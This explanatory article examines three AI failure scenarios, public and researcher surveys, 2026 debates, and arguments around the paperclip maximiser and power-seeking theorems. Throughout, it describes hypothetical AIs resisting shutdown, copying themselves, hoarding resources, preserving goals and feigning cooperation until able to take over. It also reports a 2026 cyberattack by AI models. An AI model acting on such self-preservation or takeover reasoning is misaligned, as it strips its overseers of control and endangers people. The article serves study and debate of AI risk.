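# Three failure scenarios for advanced AI: goal misspecification, power concentration and mass manipulation

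## What are the three scenarios, and how are they used in public debate?

Goal misspecification, power concentration and mass manipulation are three scenarios that people use to explain how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could go badly wrong. They differ in cause. *Goal misspecification* means giving an AI system an objective that differs from what its designers want, so any resulting disaster is an accident. *Power concentration* is a shift of political, military or economic power to a few people or organisations that others cannot check. The danger here comes from the intentions of the AI's owners, which the system carries out as designed. *Mass manipulation* means changing the beliefs or behaviour of large populations by deceptive or covert means, and it too is normally deliberate.

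Newspaper readers usually encounter goal misspecification as a fable. An engineer gives a harmless-sounding job to a superintelligent machine, meaning one far better than people at practically every mental task. The machine has no malice, but it does the job far more thoroughly than anyone wanted. In the most famous version, the *paperclip maximiser*, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible ends up converting everything in reach, including people, into paperclips. Travis M. tells the same story about money in *What's scaring people about AI?*, a study for the website Clearer Thinking. A machine whose inventor asks for as much money as possible might have to seize every resource on the planet. It would also block any attempt to switch it off, because it couldn't make money while off.

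In the power-concentration scenario, the danger comes from people who use AI to gain or keep power. Rulers have always depended on large numbers of soldiers, police, clerks and informers, any of whom might refuse an order or carry it out badly. AI could do much of their work instead. In the newspaper version, cameras recognise every face in the street and software searches private messages for signs of dissent. In a corporate version, one company has the equivalent of a billion employees, all working on whatever it chooses. The most dramatic version is the *AI-enabled coup*, in which a small group illegitimately seizes power by relying on advanced AI instead of human supporters.

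News coverage of mass manipulation is mostly about deepfakes, AI-made recordings of things that never happened, such as a candidate appearing to confess to a crime days before a vote. A larger fear is *disinformation* on a scale that no propaganda office could hire enough people to produce. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive; without that intent, it is *misinformation*. Travis M. asks readers to imagine millions of fake accounts that chat like ordinary people until, one day, they all begin pushing the same line. In other versions, the messages are also tailored, so that each voter receives the lie most likely to persuade them.

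Descriptions of these scenarios can easily mix up their causes. Within a few lines, the Clearer Thinking description of superintelligence moves from one person controlling the machine, and through it the world, to nobody being able to control it at all. The first is a power-concentration problem and the second is a goal problem, and a law or technique that helps with one may do nothing for the other.

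### Language models, rewards and agents

Much of the current evidence comes from *language models*, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and little of it involves anything like the machine in the fable. Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next word or word fragment. They then usually *train it on a reward*, which means that the model produces answers, a person or another program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The procedure relies only on the scores, so if people give high marks to confident, flattering answers, training will produce more of them, even if the developers wanted something else. Researchers call it *misalignment* when a system acts on goals that differ from those its developers, users or society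 intend.

An *AI agent* is a model that can take actions as well as produce text. Software connects it to tools such as a web browser or an email account and runs it in a loop, in which the model picks a step, receives the result and picks the next. This sometimes continues for hours without a person checking each step. Agents can do more harm than chatbots in all three scenarios because, besides giving bad advice, they can move money, copy files or run a thousand social media accounts.

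It also helps to distinguish between illustrations, arguments and forecasts. An *illustration*, such as the paperclip maximiser, makes an idea easy to picture. An *argument* gives premises and a conclusion that is meant to follow from them. A *forecast* gives the chance of an event, ideally by a specific date.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the case for the goal misspecification scenario in a passage that AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) quotes at length. He argues that a machine's objective may not match human values perfectly, because those values are very hard to pin down. He also argues that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task. Suppose a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* < *n*. The system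 will then often set the remaining *n* − *k* variables to extreme values if doing so improves the objective even slightly. If people care about one of those remaining variables, the solution may be very bad for them. For example, a routing program that scores deliveries only on speed and fuel may leave drivers too little time to sleep.

The objection that no firm would build a paperclip maximiser does not refute Russell's premises, because the maximiser only illustrates them. A vivid example can also make a risk seem greater than it is. In the 2022 interviews behind *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one scholar observed that thought experiments about superintelligence are very easy to talk about, but that this does not mean the greatest risk lies there. Forecasts need a different check, a record of past hits and misses, which cannot exist for human extinction.

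### Who uses the scenarios, and for what

Company heads have become some of the most prominent people describing these scenarios. On 26 January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, published a 20,000-word essay called "The Adolescence of Technology". He warned that AI was about to "test who we are as a species". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay more worth reading for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei also applied the power-concentration scenario to his own industry. According to You On AI Field Guide's *The Adolescence of Technology*, a short online summary, he wrote that AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies him and warned of personal fortunes in the trillions for a powerful few.

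By late 2025, some campaigners had concluded that warnings of extinction do not move people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), from the Seismic Foundation and two partner organisations, wrote that messages about *existential risk* (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) had not produced sustained mobilisation. They thought this was partly because people avoid thinking about death and have trouble understanding exponential growth. They found that concern rose when messages dealt with closer harms such as lost jobs, unstable relationships and damage to mental health.

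Ten months later, a resignation drew the attention that the campaigns had not. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not fake. Coxon said researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and he thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quoted a post in which he predicted systems that could hack anything and "acquire real power and resources". His prediction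 is close to Russell's premise about resources, but it uses everyday words and omits the hedges.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon the next day and gave a personal forecast of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, also confirmed parts of Coxon's account. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among millions of people who had just discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss such odds. Nathan Lambert gave a more deflationary account in the newsletter Interconnects, writing that yet another researcher had quit over safety and that the news spread this time because the public mood had changed and "fear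 sells".

The companies' leaders asked for restraint. In a second essay, published on 12 September, Amodei called for slower development, citing AI's growing ability to build its own successors and a July 2026 cyberattack by OpenAI models on the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that pacing would be worthwhile despite its drawbacks, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

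President Donald Trump responded on 14 September, posting that the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity was a "HOAX" and calling himself the "Hoax Buster". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026) reports that he compared the fears to warnings about climate change, which he has also dismissed. He argued that slowing AI would please only China, and that no industry's leaders had ever before called for rules that would bankrupt them. He also said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with him that the alarm was excessive.

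Trump's reply addresses runaway machines but not power concentration, a scenario in which the holder of high office may be the one misusing the AI. The hoax posts did not settle policy. By 13 October, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* was reporting that six AI companies had signed a White House accord.

### What researchers and the public say they worry about

Surveys are a better guide than headlines to what most researchers think, because headlines favor the most outspoken people. Two of the largest surveys seem at first to contradict each other.

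In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Of these, 1,345 rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years, from none to extreme. The journal version of the paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, appeared in October 2025.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) surveyed researchers who had recently published AI papers. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

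In the Clearer Thinking study, conducted in October 2025, 403 members of the US public read short descriptions of sixteen concerns and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

| Scenario | Grace and colleagues, 2023: share seeing substantial or extreme concern | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024: share naming it as their main worry | Travis M., 2025: rank among 16 concerns |
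|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended goals | Two items, 7th and 10th of 11 in the chart; each above 30% | Alignment and control 4.0%; existential risk 3.4% | Ceding control to AI 7th; superintelligence 13th |
| Power | Authoritarian control 73% | Power concentration 3.9% | Authoritarian control 3rd; concentration of power 5th |
| Deception | False information 86%; opinion manipulation 79% | Misinformation 8.8%; manipulation 1.9% | Misinformation 1st; scams and manipulation of individuals 2nd |

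The main text of Grace and colleagues' paper lists percentages for the five top-rated scenarios. For the two scenarios about wrong goals, the table instead gives their positions in the paper's chart, which runs from most to least extreme concern. One is a catastrophe caused by a powerful system with badly set goals, and the other is AI systems with the wrong goals becoming very powerful and reducing the human role in decisions. For comparison, a scenario between them in the chart, in which automation leaves most people economically powerless, drew 47%.

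The gap between 79% and 1.9% for manipulation probably reflects the questions more than any difference in opinion. On a rating list, a respondent can mark all eleven items as substantial concerns, including some that might not have come to mind otherwise. A question that allows only one answer forces a choice, so a scenario that every researcher ranked second could score close to zero. The UCL survey offers a partial check, because the same researchers also ticked possible harms on a list. Their top three were disinformation, cybercrime and the use of data without consent, the same three that members of the British public had picked in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics.

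The ranking of concerns also depends on how answers are sorted. O'Donovan and colleagues count alignment and control (4.0%), existential risk (3.4%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) as separate categories. Together these come to 12%, more than the largest single category, malicious use, at 10.6%. The share of researchers who raised at least one of these concerns is probably lower than 12%, since one answer can fall under several categories. Merging related categories would also enlarge other themes. For example, nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious, mistaken, excessive or uncritical use.

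The UCL team presents the 3% who named existential risk as a corrective to the media attention this risk gets. Ananya Karanam, who coded most of the answers, contrasts the figure with coverage of a 2025 book whose message was "If anyone builds it, everyone dies". She also says that the 3% is not the full story, because a larger group worried about controlling future AI. The figure also doesn't measure how likely researchers think extinction is, since a researcher who gives it a 5% chance may still worry more about deepfakes, which already exist.

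Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. They also presented Russell's argument to about 1,300 participants, and 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. Only 31% thought working on it was currently more valuable than working on other AI problems.

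O'Donovan and colleagues object that this approach treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey raised the possibility of extinction without specifying how it might happen. Katja Grace answered that it matters whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should cover the question. Her paper concedes that AI experts are not forecasting experts, and cites a study in which lay people's estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. It also concedes that a high concern rating could mean that a scenario is likely or that it would be disastrous, and that the data cannot distinguish between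 the two.

Subject to those cautions, some of the pattern looks solid. Deception ranks above the other two scenarios in all three surveys. Power concentration ranks above wrong goals on both rating lists, while the two are about level in the UCL answers. The public's rankings support only cautious conclusions, since the margins of error overlap for most items below the top three, and even superintelligence, in thirteenth place, averaged above "somewhat concerned". Political alignment made no significant difference to overall concern. All the fieldwork predates September 2026, and the response rates were low, at 15% for Grace and colleagues and 7.6% for the UCL team.

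### Do the dramatic scenarios distract from present harms?

Critics have long complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article written partly in reply, argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it needs to be before it deserves serious discussion. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) dismisses that year's existential-risk debate as "speculative ideology" and calls for immediate action on lost jobs, bias and concentrated computing power. It quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, who told a conference in Lisbon in November 2025 that AI "is already killing us today".

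Whittaker listed unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and the concentration of power as present harms. This list at least partly covers the power concentration and mass manipulation scenarios, so the criticism that such scenarios distract from present harms applies mainly to goal misspecification.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers, premise by premise, the charge that talk of existential risk distracts from immediate problems. It finds the charge largely unsupported, because attention to those problems has held steady or grown alongside talk of existential risk. This evidence is useful but not decisive, since both could have risen after ChatGPT appeared, and attention to present harms might have risen further without the competition.

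An experiment can deal with that difficulty, at least for individual readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the comparison. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years and how large their impact would be.

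The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They also raised the capability rating for immediate harms by 0.18 in the first study, the opposite of what a distraction effect would produce. In the second study, however, the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses (adjusted *p* = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi ran the third study, with 4,800 people, partly to see whether the earlier findings would hold up. In that study the estimate was a rise of 0.11, statistically indistinguishable from no effect, so the fall did not recur. Across all conditions, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

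These results make it hard to argue that a frightening headline makes readers worry less about other problems. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of repeated coverage, and almost none about institutions. Hoes and Gilardi also collected some rankings, but they based their test of distraction on separate ratings, which let a participant raise one worry without lowering another. A parliament with a full timetable or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between concerns. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves the question open for funding, expertise and regulation. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential governance agendas have made documented harms less visible in those areas. Testing that claim would require following grants, hearings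 and draft laws over several years.

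## Does the paperclip argument hold up?

The paperclip maximiser is worth worrying about only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Philosophers and computer scientists have tested that reasoning for about two decades. Some steps have held up well, but others need assumptions that the story leaves out.

### Where the paperclips came from

The earliest known public mention of the paperclip example is in a message that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence, sent to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003. He referred in passing to a computational intelligence "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a paper he presented at a conference in Baden-Baden that summer. Bostrom presumably wrote it some months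 earlier, so the dates don't settle who had the idea first. Yudkowsky thinks he described it in a still older message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. On the wiki of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, the older entry *Paperclip maximizer* credits Bostrom, while the newer *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* credits Yudkowsky.

Bostrom mentions paperclips twice in his paper. He first uses them as an example of a "completely arbitrary" goal, to show that a machine need not share human motives. Later he describes an accident in which well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing a machine's goals, and it turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. In the popular version of the story, which follows this later passage, people state the wrong goal and the machine carries it out.

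Yudkowsky says he had a different scenario in mind, in which the developers try to give the AI one goal, but it comes out of training with another that nobody chose and that looks random to a human observer. The way to satisfy that goal with the fewest resources happens to be making a vast number of tiny molecular structures shaped like paperclips. These structures give the AI its newer name, "squiggle maximizer". Researchers call a badly stated goal an *outer alignment* failure. When a system comes out of training with a goal other than the stated one, they call it an *inner alignment* failure.

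The two readings call for different remedies. If the problem is a badly stated goal, engineers can try to state it more carefully. But if training produces goals that nobody chose, even a perfectly stated goal may not help, and the disaster could happen without anyone asking for paperclips.

From there, both readings rely on much the same argument. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, a philosophical critique, points out that Bostrom never set it out in full, but a fair reconstruction has five premises:

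1. Someone builds an agent that is far better than people at finding and carrying out plans.
2. The agent's final goal, meaning the one it pursues for its own sake, gives no weight to human welfare.
3. Greater intelligence would not correct that goal, because almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (the *orthogonality thesis*).
4. Agents with very different final goals tend to want the same means, such as resources and survival (*instrumental convergence*), so this agent will pursue them even at people's expense.
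5. The agent has a decisive advantage, so people cannot stop it.

If all five are true, people lose control of their future and probably their lives.

### Would it be that kind of agent?

The agent in the story is an extreme case. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky defines its *utility*, the quantity it tries to maximize, as proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts. One clip that lasts ten seconds counts as much as ten clips that last one second each. More paperclips always add utility, however many already exist. Given two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, the agent always takes the one it expects to produce more utility.

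In a talk at a conference in March 2008, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave one reason why a real system would come to resemble this. If you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, you will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel without ever ending up better off by your own standards. Anyone who notices can charge you for each leg of the trip. Omohundro argued that a system able to rewrite itself would look for such inconsistencies and remove them, and would end up acting like the rational agent of economics textbooks, with a single consistent ranking of outcomes.

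Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, accepts only part of this. An agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and fixing them all takes effort. Consistency also doesn't limit what the goal can be. An agent that cares only about following its instructions, and about stopping when told to, can be as consistent as a paperclip maximiser.

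A modest goal doesn't automatically make an agent safe. Bostrom considers an agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification. If the first check leaves a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake, another might reduce that to one in a billion. The gain is minute, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it will keep checking and collecting resources to check with. This depends on there being no downside at all, since even a slight preference for using less electricity would eventually end the loop.

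Gallow raises a more basic doubt, though he sets it aside for the sake of argument. Much technology performs tasks without wanting anything, and it isn't obvious why a cleverer program that plays chess or manages money should be different. AI agents that work through a task for hours make the first premise easier to believe than it was in 2003. But a system can carry out a series of assigned tasks without having one lasting goal that governs everything it does.

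### Could something so clever have such a stupid goal?

The orthogonality thesis depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom uses the word for skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can be brilliant in this sense and still have a goal that people find pointless. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares in the ordinary way about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be superb at planning, and that planning ability is what makes an agent powerful.

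Some critics expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what is morally right and then do it. In 2008 the researcher Mark Waser called ethics "an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior". Bostrom's answer is that a machine could be extremely good at planning and still lack whatever faculty it needs to fully grasp moral truths. This answer works even if moral truths exist and anyone who fully grasps them will act on them. A human comparison is the con artist who understands victims' feelings very well and uses that knowledge to rob them.

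The psychologist Steven Pinker has made the best-known version of the objection that the paperclip machine would have to be stupid. He finds it incoherent to imagine an AI brilliant enough to rearrange matter and human brains, yet foolish enough to cause havoc by misunderstanding a simple request. He has a point against the crudest telling of the story, in which the machine takes its instructions too literally, since today's chatbots usually understand what people mean by a loosely worded request. But a machine could understand that its makers wanted a modest supply of paperclips and still act on the goal it has. A reply on LessWrong is that sacrificing love, life and variety would be stupid for a human, but isn't a mistake for an agent that values none of them.

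Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, raised a similar objection about the developers in a 2019 online debate with Stuart Russell and others. He argued that people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would not be foolish enough to give it an idiotic objective without safeguards. This is a fair reply to the version of the argument in which someone types in the wrong goal. It is a much weaker reply to Yudkowsky's version, in which the developers choose a sensible goal and training produces a different one.

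People who use Bostrom's orthogonality thesis often overlook that he presents it as a claim about what is possible in principle. He allows small exceptions, since a very simple mind may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He adds that the thesis doesn't address how easy it would be to install a particular goal. It can therefore defeat the argument that intelligence guarantees kindness, but it can't show that a badly motivated superintelligence is likely.

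For that, Bostrom relies on a separate claim, that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, than one with humanlike values. This was plausible in 2012, when readers might imagine programmers writing the goal in by hand. It is less clear for language models, which learn first from human writing. Gallow makes the related point that a system trained for a particular task seems more likely to have that task as its goal than one picked at random from every conceivable goal.

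### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) identified tendencies that he expected in advanced AI of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". His talk used the example of a chess-playing robot. Like the money-making machine in the Clearer Thinking study, the robot would resist being switched off because it can't do its job while off. It would also try to copy itself to other machines and steal resources, because more computing power means better chess. He compared it to a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

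Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He listed staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and an agent could pursue these things only as a means to its goals, just as most people file a tax return to stay out of trouble.

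This distinction also answers a separate objection from LeCun. In a 2019 essay, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those instincts, and that a machine that never evolved would have no reason to share them. The chess robot needs no such instinct, because it protects itself only so that it can play chess. Whether this reasoning holds for most goals is partly a mathematical question, which Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to answer in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

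### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Their model is a *Markov decision process*, a simplified world with a finite list of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which moves it to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A *reward function* gives each state a number. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an *optimal* policy is one that no other policy beats on a given reward function.

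Turner and colleagues ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions. They define "most" by taking a reward function and shuffling its numbers among the states in every possible way. If going right is optimal under more of the shuffled versions than going left, they say that optimal policies "tend" to go right.

A small example shows the idea. Suppose an agent can move to any one of ten end states, and will stay there for good. One is "off". The other nine might include running a factory, counting sand and sitting idle in a warehouse. Draw a value for each state independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have no chance of happening. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest value:

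P("off" is best) = 1/10

P(one of the other nine is best) = 9/10

Shuffling the values gives the same answer. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign ten different values to ten states, and the highest value lands on "off" in 9! = 362,880 of them, exactly a tenth. With 99 alternatives instead of nine, "off" would be best in only one of every hundred assignments. "Off" usually loses because it is one option among many, and the calculation does not assume any fear of death.

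The paper also gives *power* a formal definition, as the average value an agent could obtain from a given state over a range of reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the greatest total reward the agent can expect starting from state *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s* now, because the agent can't control it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over reward functions. If the ten values in the example are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can still choose any of the other nine has a power of 9/10, the average of the largest of nine draws.

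The theorem extends this reasoning to much more complicated worlds. A corollary implies that optimal policies for agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend not to end up in any one given end state, so they tend to avoid shutdown if it is such a state. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If the rules of movement stay the same but other reward functions replace the usual score, for most of them it is still optimal not to run straight into a ghost, because "game over" is a single end state and staying alive leaves thousands of others open. However, the corollary's general guarantee is weaker than nine in ten. It is only that at least as many shuffles favour ending up elsewhere as favour the given state.

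Several assumptions limit what this means for real AI. The result concerns optimal policies, which trained systems rarely find. It assumes a finite world that the agent can observe completely. It also counts all shuffles equally, which treats a developer as no more likely to reward useful work than its exact opposite. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and expect the main conclusions to hold in more realistic cases, but they state that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

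The answer also depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. If nine of the ten end states were ways of being switched off, such as being unplugged, dismantled or out of battery, and one was staying on, the same arithmetic would favour some form of shutdown nine times in ten. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, because the corollary applies to one end state at a time. But the mathematics can't determine which model fits the real world.

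Seeking power is not always the best route either. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also works through a small example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The action leading to more power is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, against 2/3 for the other. Extra options can raise a state's average value even though going there is a detour for most goals.

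Turner himself has since written that it is wrong to treat a reward function as a description of what an AI wants. During training, rewards adjust the system's internal workings, and the goals it ends up with, if any, may be quite different. If so, we can't directly infer what most trained systems would do from a theorem about most reward functions.

### Do random goals really point the same way?

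Gallow tests instrumental convergence with a different model and finds much less support for it. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown. He assigns a random number to each complete way the world could turn out, representing how well it would satisfy Sia. Sia chooses whichever action has the highest expected value. Gallow proves that, for any two actions in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one is to seize resources and the other is to leave them alone.

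With three or more actions, or a series of decisions, some patterns do appear:

- Sia is more likely to choose actions with predictable results. An action that could lead to many outcomes has a value that averages over all of them, so it is seldom the very best. Gallow thinks this may count against self-improvement, whose results are hard to foresee.
- Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave more choices for later. If five prizes are on offer, one a day, and taking one ends the game, then today's prize has only a one-in-five chance of being the favourite. Sia will usually wait.
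- Sia is often more likely to keep its present desires. Suppose that keeping them allows a later choice between *a* and *b*, while changing them guarantees *a*. Keeping them gives the better of two random values and changing them gives one, so if all the values come from the same distribution, keeping wins two times in three.

The preference for more choices looks like Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow warns against reading it as an urge to survive. Sia might, for example, have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying and the same choice again after each survival. Because playing may lead to many further choices, a random Sia is more likely to play. But plans that gain power may have less predictable results, which makes a random Sia less likely to choose them. In a later online discussion, Gallow said he had no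 idea which effect would be stronger in a given case.

Gallow concludes that the thesis contains some truth but is "mostly false", and that it does not support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. Much of his disagreement with Turner and colleagues comes from how each side describes outcomes. The agent in the ten-state example cares only about where it ends up, while Gallow's agent, Sia, can also care about how it got there. For example, a machine that values calculating pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to conquer the planet, even if conquest would let it calculate more digits later.

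A defender of Bostrom can answer that Gallow's model makes the goals too random, because it treats a bizarre preference about particular histories as no less likely than a simple wish for more digits, profit or paperclips. Companies want AI that achieves results in the world, and more money and computing power would help achieve many of them. This is a reasonable reply, but a defender who makes it gives up the claim that nearly any goal would be dangerous. The danger then depends on which goals AI systems actually acquire, and Gallow also thinks that question needs empirical work.

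In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin attacks a different part of Bostrom's argument, the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources would "promote" almost any goal. Philosophers have two main accounts of what promoting a goal means, one based on probability and the other on how well an action fits the goal. Sharadin argues that neither supports the premise, and that instrumental convergence therefore gives no reason to be frightened. One possible response is to drop the word "promote" and compare the expected results of each action directly, as Turner and colleagues do. Even then, showing that resources would be useful doesn't show that they are worth seeking. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his projects, but he doesn't try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Similarly, an AI whose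 only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it gathered vast resources first.

Even goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that comes out best in Gallow's analysis, is in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a philosophy paper by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a third co-author, argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any of its goals. But the agent still has the old goal while it decides whether to change. If it ranks its options by that goal, as Sia does, it will usually see the change as a loss. Whether real systems would preserve their goals then depends on whether they choose this way, which a definition of rationality can't settle. Goal preservation also isn't always bad for people. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that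 a machine that truly cared about people would want to go on caring.

### Would it be able to win?

An agent that wants more resources than people will let it have is dangerous only if it can get them anyway. Until then it may do better by cooperating, as ambitious people usually do. Bostrom accepts that rivals complicate the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands, and that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks easy ways to obtain and use them. His most alarming conclusions concern a *singleton*, a superintelligence with no serious opposition. He also warns against trusting good behaviour that depends on circumstances. For example, a machine that cooperates with people in order to calculate more digits of pi would do so only until it expected to get more digits by destroying them.

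In his 2003 paper, Bostrom suggested that AI might pass from roughly human level to superintelligence in days rather than years, which made a singleton seem likely. Each improvement would make the system better at producing the next. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, so steady progress takes ever more research effort. One of his examples is the improvement of computer chips. A single slow step, such as building factories or running physical experiments, can also hold up the whole process. More computing power may also bring less than proportional gains in intelligence.

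These are good reasons to doubt that an explosion is inevitable, but weaker reasons to think people would keep control, since an AI could gain a decisive advantage in another way. Software is easy to copy, as Bostrom noted, so one capable system could become a very large workforce without becoming more intelligent. LessWrong describes a slower route, in which society gradually hands over its work to AI until a system of fairly ordinary intelligence can take over the rest through some narrow trick. Slower growth would still help, because people would have more time to notice problems and more chances to correct them. Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay raises the concern that AI is increasingly able to build its own successors. That concern bears directly on Thorstad's question, but it doesn't show that the growth will be explosive.

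### The argument without paperclips

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a stronger version of the argument that doesn't depend on a mistaken instruction. They argue that modern AI is grown rather than designed. Training selects for useful behaviour, but the preferences that produce it may be strange and unintended. They compare this with evolution, which gave humans a taste for energy-rich food, after which humans invented calorie-free sweeteners. They argue that a superintelligence with similarly odd preferences would have little use for people and good reason to remove them. Developers would have only one chance, they add, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure.

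The philosopher William MacAskill, who also takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously, thinks the comparison with evolution is poor because developers, unlike evolution, can test a system in many situations, look inside it and retrain it. He also objects that an AI whose goals differ somewhat from human ones would not necessarily try to take over. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, argued in a review that the book depends on a sudden jump in ability that it doesn't defend well enough. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if progress is gradual, some system will be the first that could take over, and developers will have tested their methods only on systems that could not. That is a real difficulty, but it doesn't show that the methods will fail, so it doesn't justify the book's near-certainty about extinction.

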